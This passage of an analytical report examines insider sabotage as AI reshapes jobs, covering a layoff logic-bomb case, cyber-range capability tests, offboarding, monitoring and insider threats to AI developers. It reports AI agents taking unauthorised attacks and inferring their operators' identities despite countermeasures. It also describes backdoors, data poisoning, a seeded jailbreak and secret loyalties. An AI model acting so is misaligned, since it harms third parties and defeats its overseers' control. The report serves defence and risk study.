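Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud in April 2026. A jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May of conspiracy, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms, for which he faces up to 21 years in prison. The court planned to sentence him on 9 September, but by July the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* listed the next court date as a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026, which suggests that the court had postponed his sentencing. No news outlet appears to have reported a sentence for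 either brother.

Without AI, the attack would probably have gone much the same way. Muneeb had hacked government systems a decade earlier, and he had deleted at least two databases before his first recorded question to the AI tool about logs. A search engine could have answered that question. Even if the tool helped him hide, prosecutors still reconstructed the attack and used his questions as evidence.

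Comparing the twins is more informative. They both lost their jobs in the same meeting, had similar criminal records, and tried to get back in within five minutes. Only one brother's account still worked, and he destroyed 96 databases. The other destroyed none.

### The engineer who prepared for a layoff

DTEX, the insider-risk company that sponsored the Ponemon Institute's survey, describes a case in which AI had a larger role. An engineer at a large organisation planted a logic bomb shortly before being laid off. DTEX names neither the engineer nor the organisation, so outsiders can't check its account. It also sells the monitoring software it credits with solving the case.

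The engineer did good technical work but had a history of conflict with colleagues and was unhappy with management. About a month before the incident, the company passed them over for promotion. The engineer had started looking for another job the day before the announcement. DTEX thinks the engineer expected the layoff but acknowledges it has no direct evidence.

In the weeks before the layoff, the engineer's use of AI chat tools rose sharply and spread to tools the company had not approved. In some conversations, the engineer asked for help getting into Active Directory, the system that stores user accounts and checks logins on many company networks. The engineer also built several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside a real one. One seems to have imitated the company's Active Directory so that the engineer could test code on it. The finished logic bomb would delete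 every user account on the network once the engineer's own account disappeared.

The engineer still had no way to install the script. They spent three or four hours searching the company's shared files, where they could see the names of confidential documents but not open them. Then they messaged several colleagues, and a junior member of the security team gave the engineer access to a confidential report on a test of the company's defences. The report contained a password with high-level access that nobody had changed after the test. In their last week, the engineer put the script on a server.

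The company found the bomb during a routine review of the departed engineer's last 60 days of activity. The first clue was heavy use of AI chat sites, which the monitoring software had flagged. DTEX does not explain why the bomb had not gone off after the engineer left. The company may have disabled the engineer's account without deleting it, which would not have triggered the bomb. When investigators ran the script in a test environment, it worked.

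AI probably saved this engineer time, but there is little reason to think it made the attack possible. Investigators found similar scripts in a public code collection and think the engineer adapted them. People wrote logic bombs long before chatbots existed, including the bank employee who quit over his bonus and did $3 million of damage. The code would also have been useless without the password, which came from a colleague.

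DTEX argues that AI shortens the time between a grievance and working malicious code. That could matter to someone who expects to lose access within weeks. But it is unclear from the case how long this skilled engineer would have needed without AI.

### What AI adds at each stage

Both attacks went through roughly the same stages. The insider found something worth attacking, got the access needed, prepared, did the damage or set it up, and tried to hide it. AI can help with every stage, but much more with some than with others.

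AI could help insiders find important systems and data they don't already know about, because it can read documents and code far faster than a person can. Muneeb Akhter had worked at Opexus for sixteen months and needed little help finding its databases, but someone in another department would have known much less. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described an experiment with an AI agent in a closed test environment. AISI reported that, despite countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of one of the people operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent on an employee's laptop would usually have much more information to read.

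AI can help an insider gain access by looking for mistakes in how a company has set up its systems, such as a storage folder that anyone on the network can change. AISI's engineers used advanced models to hunt for such mistakes on their research platform in July 2026, and a disgruntled employee could do the same without telling anyone what he found. AI can't supply a password that only the security team knows. The engineer in DTEX's case got one by asking a person.

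AI helps most obviously with preparing the sabotage, because it writes code. A buggy logic bomb may never go off, or may go off early and expose its author, so AI raises the chance of success by improving the code, as well as saving time. The gain is largest for people who can't program. Someone who can, like the engineer, gains mostly speed.

Deleting data takes little skill, as the Akhter case shows, and companies with good backups can often restore it. Falsifying data without anyone noticing is harder. The laid-off developer in the 2005 study changed 4,000 price records to false figures, which customers or colleagues were likely to spot. A language model can produce thousands of entries that look normal, so AI could help insiders more with falsifying data than with deleting it. Neither of the two recent cases involved falsified data.

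Insiders are easier to identify than outside hackers in one respect, because the employer can list everyone who had access and check which of them had just lost a job. Both insiders also created new evidence by using AI. DTEX presumes that the engineer chose an unapproved Chinese chatbot to avoid the company's monitoring, but investigators still read the conversations. Current models are probably better at avoiding detection than the one Muneeb consulted in early 2025, and security testers have begun to measure that skill.

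### What the strongest models can do alone

The insiders in these two cases used the AI tools of their time, and tests of newer models show what insiders might be able to do next. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into and take over step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. In AISI's tests in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

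Eight months later, models were solving a much harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in, so a model has to find a route they never intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

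The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

That mistake matters less for insiders than for outsiders. An employee also starts with a working account and some knowledge of the network, so a head start is realistic. The lack of defenders matters more, because in a real company somebody might notice an accountant's laptop probing the servers at midnight.

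Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found similar progress on separate challenges when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The FrontierCyber challenges involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack and recover from its own mistakes.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
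|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges at least once. These included tests of evasion, the skill of avoiding detection.

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Later models exceeded the new trend. A judgment about what AI adds to an insider's abilities can therefore go out of date in a few months, and the Akhter case is almost two years old.

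All of these tests measured the model working alone. That is useful for judging unskilled insiders, because if they handed over the whole task, they could do roughly what the model can do by itself. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Someone using a model that could do this would not need to know how to carry out the attack.

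### How much novices gain

A model's test score doesn't measure how much better a person does with its help, since people may ask the wrong questions or fail to spot a wrong answer. The best experiments on this come from biology, where researchers worry that AI could help beginners make dangerous viruses.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI, while the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the programs that screen out dangerous requests switched off.

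AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and there were signs of one. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical one, with a plausible range from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

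Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For another task, they often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing these errors.

The gains were much larger for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on biology questions and coding problems. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In one coding exercise, the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 with only the internet. The exception was a test that required long written answers about viruses, on which the two groups scored about the same.

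The second study is probably the better guide to computer sabotage, which happens at a screen. A person who asks AI for a script can run it, see that it failed and ask for a correction within a minute, whereas Hong's students had to wait days to learn whether their cells had survived. The laboratory trial is more relevant to physical sabotage, such as contaminating a clean room or ruining tyres on a production line. It suggests that AI from 2025 would have added little to what a worker could already do by hand.

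Neither study tested how well people could damage a company. Their participants also differ from insiders, who know the systems they work with every day. That knowledge could make AI more useful, because an employee can tell when an answer doesn't fit his company's network. But it could also mean he needs less help from AI.

### Refusals and open-weight models

AISI and Hong's team both removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. Ordinary users of commercial chatbots face several safeguards. Companies train models to decline harmful requests. They also screen conversations with separate programs called classifiers and ban people who break the rules.

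These safeguards work less well against insiders than against most other attackers, because an insider's requests look like normal work. Administrators delete databases, clear logs and write scripts that remove user accounts. Nothing in Muneeb Akhter's question about logs showed that Opexus had fired him nine minutes earlier. A model that refused every such question would mostly be refusing honest administrators. Refusals should work better against someone who tries to break into systems outside their job, because the request itself is suspicious.

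Anyone can avoid these controls by using an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. People can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. The developer can't monitor or withdraw those copies or ban their users, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Open-weight models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Refusals hardly affected the results. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models, compared with an estimated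 $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

If the gap between open and closed models stays the same, open models could match GPT-6 Astra's results in the first half of 2027. AISI warns against assuming this, because its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

Running a model at home would also keep an insider's conversations with it out of the employer's records. That would have made the engineer in DTEX's case harder to catch. But a model on a home computer can't see or change anything at work unless the insider connects the two, which could attract attention.

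### Agents that act with their user's access

An insider who gets advice from a chatbot still has to act on it, whereas an AI agent can act on its own, using accounts the user has connected to it. When an employee tells an agent to tidy up some files, the server usually receives commands that look as if the employee typed them. Neither Muneeb Akhter nor the engineer seems to have used an agent, so the cases give no direct evidence about agents.

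Agents could add most to an attack when time is short. Muneeb spent about an hour deleting databases. An agent with the same access could have worked on many databases at once and looked up any commands he didn't know. The total damage might not have been much greater, since his account had limited access. But an employer that notices an attack after ten minutes loses far more if the attacker can do an hour's work in that time.

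Agents could also help an insider avoid blame, because they sometimes do harm that nobody asked for. AISI found in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains (corrupting software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI had also reported an incident during its own testing in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A saboteur could tell an agent to destroy something and then claim that it had malfunctioned, and investigators would need a record of his instructions to prove otherwise. An honest employee whose agent really did malfunction could also fall under suspicion.

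AI agents make it even harder to tell sabotage from negligence. An employee could give an agent far more access than it needs, along with a vague instruction, and hope that something goes wrong. If it did, the records would look much like those of a careless colleague.

### Is it access or skill that limits insiders?

The case files suggest that lack of skill seldom stopped saboteurs. In the 2005 study, 61% used only simple methods. Sohaib Akhter had hacking experience but could do nothing once Opexus had closed his account. DTEX describes North Korean IT workers who were dismissed by a blockchain company and then tried to get back into its main database and run destructive code, but failed because the company had already revoked their access. If access is what limits insiders, AI makes little difference, because insiders who have access can do damage without its help and can't use it to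 do damage once they lose that access.

That argument is convincing for system administrators but weaker for everyone else, because the case files include only people who attacked. About 86% of the saboteurs in the 2005 study held technical jobs. That could be because they had the access, because they knew how to use it, or both, and we can't tell which from the files. If some aggrieved staff in other departments did nothing because they didn't know how, AI could remove that obstacle. For example, a support agent who can change thousands of customers' accounts already has enough access to do serious harm, and AI could write a script to make the changes in bulk.

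At the hypothetical firm with 10,000 staff, 100 of them administrators, the expected harm from sabotage was about $50,000 a year, half of it from the administrators. If AI made every administrator's attempt succeed, the figure would rise to about $75,000. If AI instead did nothing for administrators, but let one in twenty of the ordinary users who attempt sabotage gain an administrator's powers and do an administrator's damage, the figure would rise to about $300,000, because there are 99 ordinary users for every administrator.

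The answer depends heavily on how often an ordinary employee using AI could turn a basic account into a powerful one without anyone stopping them. The one-in-twenty figure is only an assumption. Zero Energy suggests that the strongest models could often do the technical part, but AISI measured that with the safeguards off and nobody defending the network. An experiment like Hong's could measure the chance directly by giving office workers basic accounts on a simulated company network, letting half of them use AI and having a security team watch for intruders. Nobody appears to have published one.

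## What can employers do to prevent and detect sabotage when AI cuts jobs?

An employer can't be sure how a dismissed programmer will feel, but it can close his access to limit what he can delete. Companies call this offboarding. It usually starts when the personnel department tells IT who is leaving and when. IT staff then disable his account in the central login system, end any open connections, change the passwords he shared with colleagues, and collect his building pass and laptop.

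Known saboteurs exploited gaps in several of these steps. Muneeb Akhter and the fired software engineer in the 2005 study used connections that their employers had left open, and the laid-off developer used a coworker's password.

Companies now rent much of their software from outside suppliers, which creates more ways for people to keep access after IT has disabled their main account. Valence Security's *Offboarding Under Pressure* (2026) describes several. Some outside services let staff log in with a separate password that the central system doesn't control. AI tools that an employee connected to company data can stay connected after he leaves, and links that let anyone open a shared file can keep working. Valence sells software that finds such gaps and gives no figures for how common they are, but the gaps are easy to verify.

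In ASIS International's *In the Wake of Mass Layoffs, Insider Threats Multiply*, the insider-risk consultant Val LeTellier says that large cuts overwhelm the normal offboarding process, so accounts stay open and laptops don't come back. Chuck Randolph, a security executive, adds that companies often don't tell their security teams about cuts until the last minute because they fear the news will leak.

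The 2005 study gives a rough idea of how much sabotage better offboarding could prevent. Closing accounts promptly would have blocked the easiest way in for the 26% of insiders whose old accounts still worked, and more thorough offboarding would have stopped some of the 31% who got in after losing their access. The other 43% were still authorised to use the systems, so employers also need protections against people who still have access.

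### Second approvals and backups

One such protection is separation of duties, which means nobody can complete a dangerous operation alone. For example, a company can set up its databases so that a second administrator has to approve every deletion. Muneeb Akhter couldn't have deleted 96 databases in an hour if each deletion had needed a colleague's approval. The rule fails if two people with access cooperate.

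A rule that requires a second person's approval also needs enough staff. If a company replaces four of its five administrators with AI agents, no second person is left to approve anything. An agent's approval gives little protection if the remaining administrator controls the agent. Job cuts can therefore remove this protection just when staff have the most reason to be angry.

The engineer in DTEX's case obtained a powerful password from a junior colleague. Changing the password after the security test would have prevented this, but requiring a second approval might not have. DTEX reports that the company has since written rules for each team about who may see what, so that junior staff have grounds to refuse such requests.

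When other safeguards fail, backups limit the loss to data added since the last usable copy. A company can find out how old that copy is, and whether it works, by practising a full recovery. It should also keep a copy that no single administrator can erase, because some saboteurs damage the backups first. Falsified data is harder to undo because each new backup copies the false records too. The company then needs copies from before the falsification began and some way to tell which records are wrong.

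Offboarding can set off an attack. The engineer's logic bomb would have deleted every user account once the engineer's own account disappeared. Employers are therefore safer disabling a leaver's account first and deleting it only after checking what the person did in the preceding weeks. The engineer's employer reviews at least the last 60 days of activity for everyone whose employment it ends, which is how it found the bomb.

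### What CISA added in 2026

On 9 September 2026 CISA published the first revision of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* since 2020. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), CISA now advises employers to plan involuntary departures with IT and security staff, remove departing employees' physical and remote access according to risk, recover their equipment, and not let them enter the premises unescorted.

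The guide also covers the security risks of remote work, including those from home internet connections and from company equipment, documents and storage devices kept at home. It advises employers to review their security procedures and training for people who work outside the main office. Layoffs make this more pressing, because many people now learn of them at home. According to ASIS International, McDonald's asked its corporate staff to work remotely for a week in April 2023 so that it could announce hundreds of layoffs online. This approach keeps upset people out of the building but leaves company laptops in their homes.

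Reports disagree about what the guide says on AI. Security Today describes warnings that insiders with privileged access could alter a model's parameters or poison its training data by adding false or harmful examples. It also mentions leaks through unapproved AI tools. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice*, reports that the new material covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) gives the same account. Mascellino attributes this description to CISA, while Security Today gives more detail of the section itself. The most likely explanation is that the guide includes the warnings about models but CISA didn't emphasise them when it announced the update.

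Several security executives told SecureWorld that the guide neglects AI agents. An employee who leaves may have set up agents with accounts of their own, which don't appear on a list of departing staff. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust recommended giving agents only the access they need, and only while they need it.

### How monitoring software picks people out

Behaviour analytics software looks for insiders who still have access. It records actions such as logins, file searches and website visits, works out what is normal for each person and for colleagues in similar jobs, and raises an alert when someone deviates from it. In DTEX's case, the engineer's heavy use of AI chat sites stood out, and so did the engineer's virtual machines, because colleagues only occasionally used one. Neither fact proves bad intent, but investigators used the two together to decide where to look.

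Analysts usually receive more alerts than they can read, so companies have begun to use AI to sort them. A language model can group the alerts about one person, summarise the records behind them and suggest which alerts to open first. It can also read material that older software couldn't interpret, such as managers' notes. The weekly notes on DTEX's engineer showed growing discontent between the refused promotion and the layoff, but the company noticed the trend only afterwards. It now plans to place such employees in a "disgruntled" group, so that related activity triggers an alert. A model reading managers' notes could mistake a manager's dislike of an employee for the employee's own anger.

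AI has also given investigators new evidence, because insiders who might once have told nobody about a plan now sometimes leave a written record of it in conversations with chatbots. DTEX's software wasn't running on the server where the engineer left the bomb, and no technical record tied the engineer to it. The breakthrough came from the engineer's chatbot conversations.

Employers can set up AI agents to log who gave each instruction, what it was, and every action the agent then took. With that log, an investigator can usually tell whether an employee asked for a deletion or the agent malfunctioned. The employer has to give each agent its own account instead of letting it use the employee's, and store the logs where the employee can't erase them. These measures don't help if the insider plans the attack with an open-weight model on a home computer.

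### 500 suspects and at most one saboteur

Mika Aalto, who runs the security-training company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles" because everyone being monitored is allowed to be there.

Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, and one of them will commit sabotage in the next year. That rate, 100 per million, is within the wide range of base rate estimates. Suppose also that 80% of future saboteurs show some warning sign, as in the 2005 study, and that 5% of other staff show one too. The 5% is an assumption, because nobody has measured it.

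The software will flag about 500 innocent people, which is 5% of 9,999. There is an 80% chance that it will also flag the saboteur. The chance that any one flagged person is the saboteur is therefore:

**0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 500) = 0.16%, or about one in 630**

A flagged person is 16 times as likely as the average employee to be the saboteur, so the sign is informative. But at least 499 in every 500 flagged people are innocent, and the software misses the saboteur one time in five. The table shows how these results change with the assumptions.

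| Assumptions | People flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| As above | About 500 | 0.16% |
| 20% of innocent staff show the sign, not 5% | About 2,000 | 0.04% |
| Six future saboteurs, not one | About 505 | 0.95% |
| Two unrelated signs required, each as common as the first | About 26 | 2.5% |
| A rare sign, shown by half of saboteurs and one in 10,000 other staff | 1 or 2 | 33% |

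A layoff could easily produce the behavior in the second row, since people who fear for their jobs argue more and apply for work elsewhere. In DTEX's case, someone warned the company that the engineer might leave, but managers saw this as a natural reaction to the refused promotion. DTEX calls this a missed opportunity, but the judgment was reasonable at the time, because most people who react that way never harm anyone. Unusual use of AI is also weak evidence on its own. SecureWorld notes that even CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, under a temporary exception.

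The fourth row is optimistic because warning signs tend to occur together. An employee who quarrels with his manager may also start arriving late, so more innocent people would show both signs than the calculation assumes.

A 0.16% chance justifies steps that do no harm to an innocent person. Reviewing each of the 500 people's access for half an hour would take 250 hours, and it would probably turn up access that some of them no longer need. Managers can ask people how they are coping and offer help. CISA's *Managing Insider Threats* recommends continuous monitoring only when an assessment suggests that someone has the interest, motive and ability to attempt a harmful act.

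The same 0.16% chance can't justify a dismissal, a disciplinary hearing or a warning to colleagues. An employer that punished all 500 people would wrong at least 499 of them, and in the MERIT model a sanction can deepen a grievance. The one-in-three chance in the last row is a good reason to investigate immediately, but the person is still more likely to be innocent and could be, for example, an engineer testing how the company would recover from an attack.

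Employers can avoid much of this problem by starting with what employees can access instead of how they behave. A company with 100 administrators can review all of their access rights without judging anyone's mood or treating anyone as a suspect.

### Explanation, severance and support

The evidence that fair treatment prevents sabotage is indirect. The best evidence for explanations is Greenberg's pay-cut study, in which theft rose less at the plant where managers explained the cut fully. The best evidence for severance pay is the Brazilian finding that unemployment benefits reduced crime until they ran out. LeTellier says that generous severance and continued health insurance reduce insider incidents, but he gives no data.

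The case for notice and retraining is weaker. Notice gives people time to find work, but it also lengthens the period when they have a grievance and access. Retraining might help if it leads to a job, since layoffs in Medellín raised arrests less among people with better prospects. Nobody appears to have tested whether retraining reduces sabotage, and a course that doesn't lead to a job could add to resentment.

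CERT has studied the broader idea that people who feel their employer supports them are less likely to harm it. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) contrasts "negative incentives", such as restrictions, monitoring and punishment, with "positive incentives" that make employees want to act in the organisation's interest.

The researchers first examined three incidents in which disgruntled insiders deliberately caused harm. They rated each insider's engagement with the job, connection with coworkers, and sense of support from the organisation on a scale from −2 to +2. Only support was rated negative in all three cases. Two of the insiders stayed on fairly good terms with their colleagues while betraying their organisation, so an employer watching only for quarrels would probably have missed them.

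Moore and colleagues then surveyed 23 people who worked on insider threats, each at a different organisation. The respondents estimated how supported staff at their organisation felt and how often staff used computers to steal or commit sabotage. Respondents who reported more support also reported less theft and sabotage, and the link was statistically significant.

That result is weak evidence. The same person estimated both things for each organisation, so a pessimist could have rated both badly. The cause may also run the other way, with organisations becoming stricter and less supportive after several incidents. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they can't generalise from the survey. They also built a simulation in which positive incentives reduced incidents and costs, but it rests on assumptions they call arguable.

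A later article on the same work, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, argues more confidently that employers should adopt such practices now. Its most useful advice is to pair each control with a measure that makes it fairer. Employers should offer confidential grievance procedures alongside punishments, and investigators should look for evidence that clears a suspect as well as evidence of guilt. These measures cost little and are worth having even if they never prevent an attack.

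### Does monitoring make staff behave worse?

Intensive monitoring sometimes works. It found the logic bomb before the bomb went off, and the people most able to do serious damage are often skilled enough to avoid simpler controls. Monitoring can also clear an innocent employee after an accident. Accidents may become more common after layoffs, because fewer people do the same work. ASIS International gives the example of a three-hour Twitter outage that one engineer caused with a single change.

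Some research suggests that monitoring can also increase misconduct. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to ignore instructions, work slowly on purpose, steal equipment and damage workplace property. This may be because employers monitor people they already distrust, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave tasks to 200 employees, told half that they would be under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who expected surveillance cheated more.

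Thiel and colleagues argue that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their conduct because they shift the responsibility to whoever is watching. Fair treatment weakened this effect, as monitored participants cheated less when the experimenter was respectful and paid them the promised reward.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* and found a correlation of only 0.09 between electronic monitoring and misconduct at work. Monitoring had no relationship with performance and slightly increased stress.

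Most of this research is about employers who track productivity, for example by recording screens or counting keystrokes. Recording who changes a critical database is less intrusive, so staff may resent it less. The misconduct in the studies was also mostly minor. A company might accept a few more long lunches for a better chance of catching someone who could destroy its records. But the monitoring affects all 10,000 staff in order to catch one saboteur, so even a slight effect on everyone else counts against it.

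How employers monitor people also matters. *Article published* (2025), from the German university FAU, describes an experiment in which 886 people considered workplace scenarios. They were less willing to accept monitoring when managers could see the data, which is a reason to give only a small security team access to it. The psychologist Daniel Ravid, interviewed in Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, found that workers who understood how their employer monitored them and used the data felt more fairly treated and more satisfied with their jobs.

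The practical compromise is to closely watch the most important systems, whoever uses them, and individuals only when there is a specific reason. DTEX also recommends putting monitoring software on critical servers.

The law limits what employers can do, and the limits vary by country. Scientific American contrasts the European Union's strong privacy protections with the far weaker ones in the United States. European data-protection law also generally restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, so automatically dismissing someone over a risk score would be hard to defend. American law protects many employees who discuss pay and conditions with one another. Software that searches messages for discontent could pick up these protected conversations, including those of people organising a union, especially during a dispute over AI layoffs.

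### Humane notice or immediate lockout

Employers are safest closing a worker's accounts before or while they tell him he is losing his job. Muneeb Akhter began deleting databases within minutes of losing his job. But people whose logins stop working without warning may feel treated like criminals, and the fired information chief said he hacked his old company because he felt humiliated.

The law often prevents employers from keeping large layoffs secret until the last day. In the United States, employers with 100 or more workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and European employers generally have to consult workers' representatives before large cuts.

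Employers can ease the conflict by ending an administrator's privileged access before ending the job. A manager can tell him in person that his job is being cut while IT staff remove his power to delete data. He can then keep his salary, his email and his contact with colleagues for the notice period. If the company does this to every administrator who leaves, and explains the rule when it hires them, the removal isn't an accusation. In a firm of 10,000 with 100 administrators, the other 9,900 could mostly keep working normally, with limits on anyone who can change customers' accounts in bulk. Nobody has tested this, but it fits the finding that most saboteurs had started out with privileged access.

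An employer can't cut off an administrator's access while it needs him to hand his job over to an AI system. It can have a colleague work beside him and follow his written instructions while he is still there, which would expose most gaps, careless or deliberate. A bonus for finishing the handover gives him a reason to do it well, although it may not make him less angry.

Locking people out also doesn't work when a company announces cuts years in advance, as Procter & Gamble did. The company can't lock out thousands of people for four years, and it doesn't know which of them will lose their jobs. It has to rely on second approvals and tested backups, which work without anyone guessing who is angry.

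## What could an insider do to an AI developer, and who might do it?

When an insider wipes an ordinary company's database, the company and its customers bear most of the loss, and good backups undo much of it. Theft or sabotage at a company that builds powerful AI models could also put people who have no dealings with the company at risk. A thief who copies a model can give it to a government or publish it, and the company can't make it secret again. If an insider corrupts a model before release, the fault reaches everyone who uses it.

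AI developers therefore stand out in the estimate of expected harm because a successful act could do more damage there, even if attempts are as rare as elsewhere. A hypothetical developer with 5,000 staff would have about three malicious acts a year at the highest base rate and one every 200 years at the lowest. Even the lowest rate could matter if a single success harmed millions of people.

Developers would bear only part of that harm. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that companies have a strong incentive to keep their services running because outages cost them revenue, but doubt that market incentives alone will produce funding for the research needed to keep models free of secret tampering.

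*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) groups the harms into theft of model weights, sabotage of research, and misuse of internal models. The table splits sabotage in two because breaking a training run is very different from planting a hidden behaviour. The detection times are rough judgments because there are few cases.

| Harm | Access it needs | When the company would probably notice |
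|---|---|---|
| Stealing model weights | Permission to read the files, or control of an account that has it | Soon if it watches for large transfers, otherwise perhaps only when the copy turns up |
| Disrupting training or research | Permission to change training code or shared computers | Days or weeks if the damage is crude, much longer if it looks like a bug |
| Planting a hidden behaviour | Permission to change training data or replace the finished model | Months, or never |
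| Misusing an unreleased model | A login to the model, ideally to a version without safeguards | When someone reads the logs, or after the harm |

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model as freely as an open-weight one, and the developer cannot stop him. Copying also leaves the original intact, so no outage alerts anyone to the theft.

Unreleased models are the most valuable to steal, but Delaney and colleagues think their weights are at least as hard to steal as those of released models.

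The clearest public example of a leak came to light in January 2024, when Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a version of one of its older models. That person was an insider in the broad sense, because Mistral had given the customer access. No employee of a leading developer appears to have been publicly accused of stealing the weights of its best model.

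### Disrupting training or research

Crude damage to a model is easy to spot. Banerjee and Aarne explain that developers save copies throughout training and record how well each performs, so they can notice a sudden drop and go back to an earlier copy.

Damage that resembles an ordinary bug could last longer, because experiments often fail for innocent reasons. If someone spoils an experiment, the researcher may conclude that the idea was bad and drop it, and nobody would then look for a culprit.

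The company loses time and money in such cases, but people outside it could also be harmed if the insider targets safety work. Delaney and colleagues warn that an insider could undermine safety research or corrupt the tests that developers use to judge a model. The developer might then release a dangerous model, believing it to be safe.

### Planting a hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound software for most customers and flawed software for one government. A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger and would work for one person or group whenever it had the chance, while appearing to serve its users.

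Outsiders can attempt a backdoor by putting text on the public web and hoping that a developer trains on it. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. But outsiders can't control whether a developer's filters remove their text. An insider may be able to reach the smaller, mostly private sets of examples that developers use later in training to shape a model's behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check that data less carefully than text from the web.

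The developer would find some hidden behaviours easily. Testers could catch a model that always favours one political party by asking it enough political questions. Backdoors are much harder to find. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a programme on detecting them that began in 2020 at IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights worked best on small models. Working backwards to find the trigger, the input that activates the backdoor, worked better on larger ones but took a lot of computing. Neither approach solved the problem for large language models, because people can type so many different things into them.

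Even after finding a backdoor, the researchers could reduce its effect but could not be sure they had removed it. They also found that models pick up similar weaknesses by accident, so a developer that discovers one can't assume somebody planted it.

Reese and colleagues tested models from public collections and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. Banerjee and Aarne say attacks are already happening, but their example is small. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code that later let users get past the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The two accounts are compatible, and neither involves an insider.

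The closest insider case happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company said that someone had changed Grok's written instructions without authorisation and got around its review process. Users noticed within a day, and xAI could restore the old instructions. A change to the model's weights would have been harder to find and reverse.

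Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the worst long-term threat. When they wrote, they thought models lacked the intelligence and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, but they expected this to change soon. Models have improved considerably since.

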